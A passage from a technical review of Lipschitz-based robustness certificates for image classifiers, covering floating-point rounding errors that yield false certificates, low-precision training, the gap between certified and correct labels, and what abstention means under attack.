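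*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for the matrix products and adds a proved bound on their rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the same CIFAR-10 network, and the bounds agree with the exact method's to about ten significant digits.

### Rounding inside the network

The verified program still assumes that the network itself computes exactly. A network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic is not Lipschitz, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. Lipschitz bounds are usually somewhat loose, but Murray found that this slack does not always absorb the jumps. A search produced false certificates for all three networks in Tobler and colleagues' tests, but only at radii between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, attacks on the certified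 test images found no false certificates.

Murray then altered the MNIST network to make rounding matter. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they don't affect the Lipschitz constants because they only alter biases. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes small differences between the values. The altered network was still 98.3% accurate, and the exact-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified radius that received a different label. A similar change to the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

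To prevent this, Murray subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin. The program certifies an image only if

margin − Kε − (E₀ + E_ε) > 0

for every rival class. Here E₀ bounds the error in the margin at the image itself, and E_ε bounds the error at any input within ε of it. The check needs both because the program sees only a rounded margin at the image and has to guarantee that the rounded margin stays positive everywhere in the ball.

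This check lowers certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, from 79.5% to 78.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network's values with those from a 64-bit run before deployment gives a tighter error bound and raises the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. The lost certificates may still have been correct, because the bound assumes the worst rounding error at every layer.

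Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the length of the images as vectors, which is about 207 times the radius. Rounding error grows with this length, while the change the certificate already allows for grows with the radius. On a set of handwritten characters where the ratio was only 35, a network with the same hidden layers lost about one point. Using 64-bit arithmetic removes the loss on every benchmark. The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

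A computer has checked the proofs behind this method, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The theory also assumes an activation that acts on each value separately, which excludes MinMax. It should be possible to extend the theory to MinMax, since MinMax only reorders values and adds no rounding.

### What low-precision training leaves to check

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. If rounding left 32 layers with a spectral norm of 1.004 instead of 1, certified radii that assume a 1-Lipschitz network could be 14% too large. The optimiser makes the matrices orthogonal again after every epoch, but storing them in bfloat16 would make them slightly non-orthogonal. Hu and colleagues do not state the precision they use for the final weights or the certificates. Brau and colleagues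 warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

The weights are easy to check. A program can copy them into 64-bit numbers without loss, bound each spectral norm by Gram iteration, and use the product of these bounds as the Lipschitz bound instead of 1. The same check would catch failures in other layers. For example, Lai and colleagues found that the iterations in LOT layers can produce a matrix that is not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

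Rounding error while the network runs is harder to bound. Murray's analysis is useful only if a layer's width times the largest relative rounding error is far below 1. For a LipNeXt of width 2,048, this value is 8 in bfloat16 and about 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic. Processors can reduce the error by adding up low-precision products in 32-bit arithmetic, but Murray leaves that case to future work. For now, the safer choice is to train in bfloat16 but certify and deploy at higher precision.

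### A stable answer can still be wrong

A certificate guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same within the certified radius. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the network makes its prediction.

Murray reports both certified accuracy and the share of all test inputs that each network certifies. Subtracting the first from the second gives the share certified with a wrong label. The table shows the results before any allowance for rounding. HIGGS is a particle-physics benchmark with two classes.

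| Benchmark and radius | Certified, right | Certified, wrong | Abstains | Accuracy when it answers | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 4.1% | 16.4% | 95.1% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 10.2% | 53.9% | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.7% | 20.2% | 17.1% | 75.6% | 71.9% |

On CIFAR-10, more than a fifth of the certified labels are wrong. Abstaining still removes many errors, since the network is right on 77.9% of the images it answers, compared with 57.7% of all images. On HIGGS, abstaining helps much less, and almost a quarter of the certified labels are wrong. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct when the classifier is inaccurate.

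### One distance and one radius

The certificates in this field mostly cover ℓ2 perturbations, and the usual radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, excludes some changes that nobody would notice. For example, brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level out of 255 changes the image by √3072/255, or about 0.217, in ℓ2 distance.

Many attack tests instead limit the ℓ∞ distance to 8/255. Like the TRADES attack, they allow changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about twelve times the usual ℓ2 radius. A 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin of 2.46 to certify an image against all of these changes. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Lai and colleagues' BRONet falls from 81.6% on clean images to 21.0% under such attacks. This does not contradict its certificates, which never covered such large changes. BRONet still has some resistance, since the conventional network that Yang and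 colleagues tested fell to 0.0% at nearly the same ℓ∞ radius.

Conversely, a guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to a size of 0.031, because an attacker can put the whole change into a single input value.

The margin argument works for any such distance. In Brau and colleagues' general formula, the certified radius under the ℓ∞ distance is the margin divided by 2L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant under that distance. But orthogonal layers do not keep this constant at 1. Rotating the point (1, 1) clockwise by 45 degrees moves it to (√2, 0), which increases its largest coordinate from 1 to about 1.41. A network for ℓ∞ certification must therefore be built with different layers.

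### What abstention means for the user

Suppose an attacker may have altered an image by up to ε before the network receives it. If the network returns a label with a certificate of radius ε, the certificate covers the original image, which is at most ε away. The user then knows, without seeing the original, that the attack did not change the label.

The attacker may still make the network abstain, because moving an image by a distance d can reduce its certified radius by up to d. The network is certain to answer after an attack of size ε only if the original radius was more than 2ε. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of images correctly at 36/255 and 58.8% at 72/255, so under attacks of size 36/255 it is guaranteed to return the correct label for only about 58.8% of images. It might abstain on the 14.4% that are certified at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

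Someone who needs an answer for every image can use the underlying classifier's prediction whenever the network abstains. LipNeXt then keeps its full clean accuracy of 85.0%, and at least 73.2% of its answers remain correct under attacks of size 36/255. But this combined system is not globally robust, because an attacker may be able to change the uncertified labels, as with any unprotected network.

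Another option is to pass these images to human reviewers. Even without an attack, LipNeXt would abstain on 11.8% to 26.8% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on how many of its wrong predictions it certifies. On ImageNet, the range is 15.8% to 58.8%. An attacker who forces more abstentions could overwhelm the reviewers without changing a certified label.
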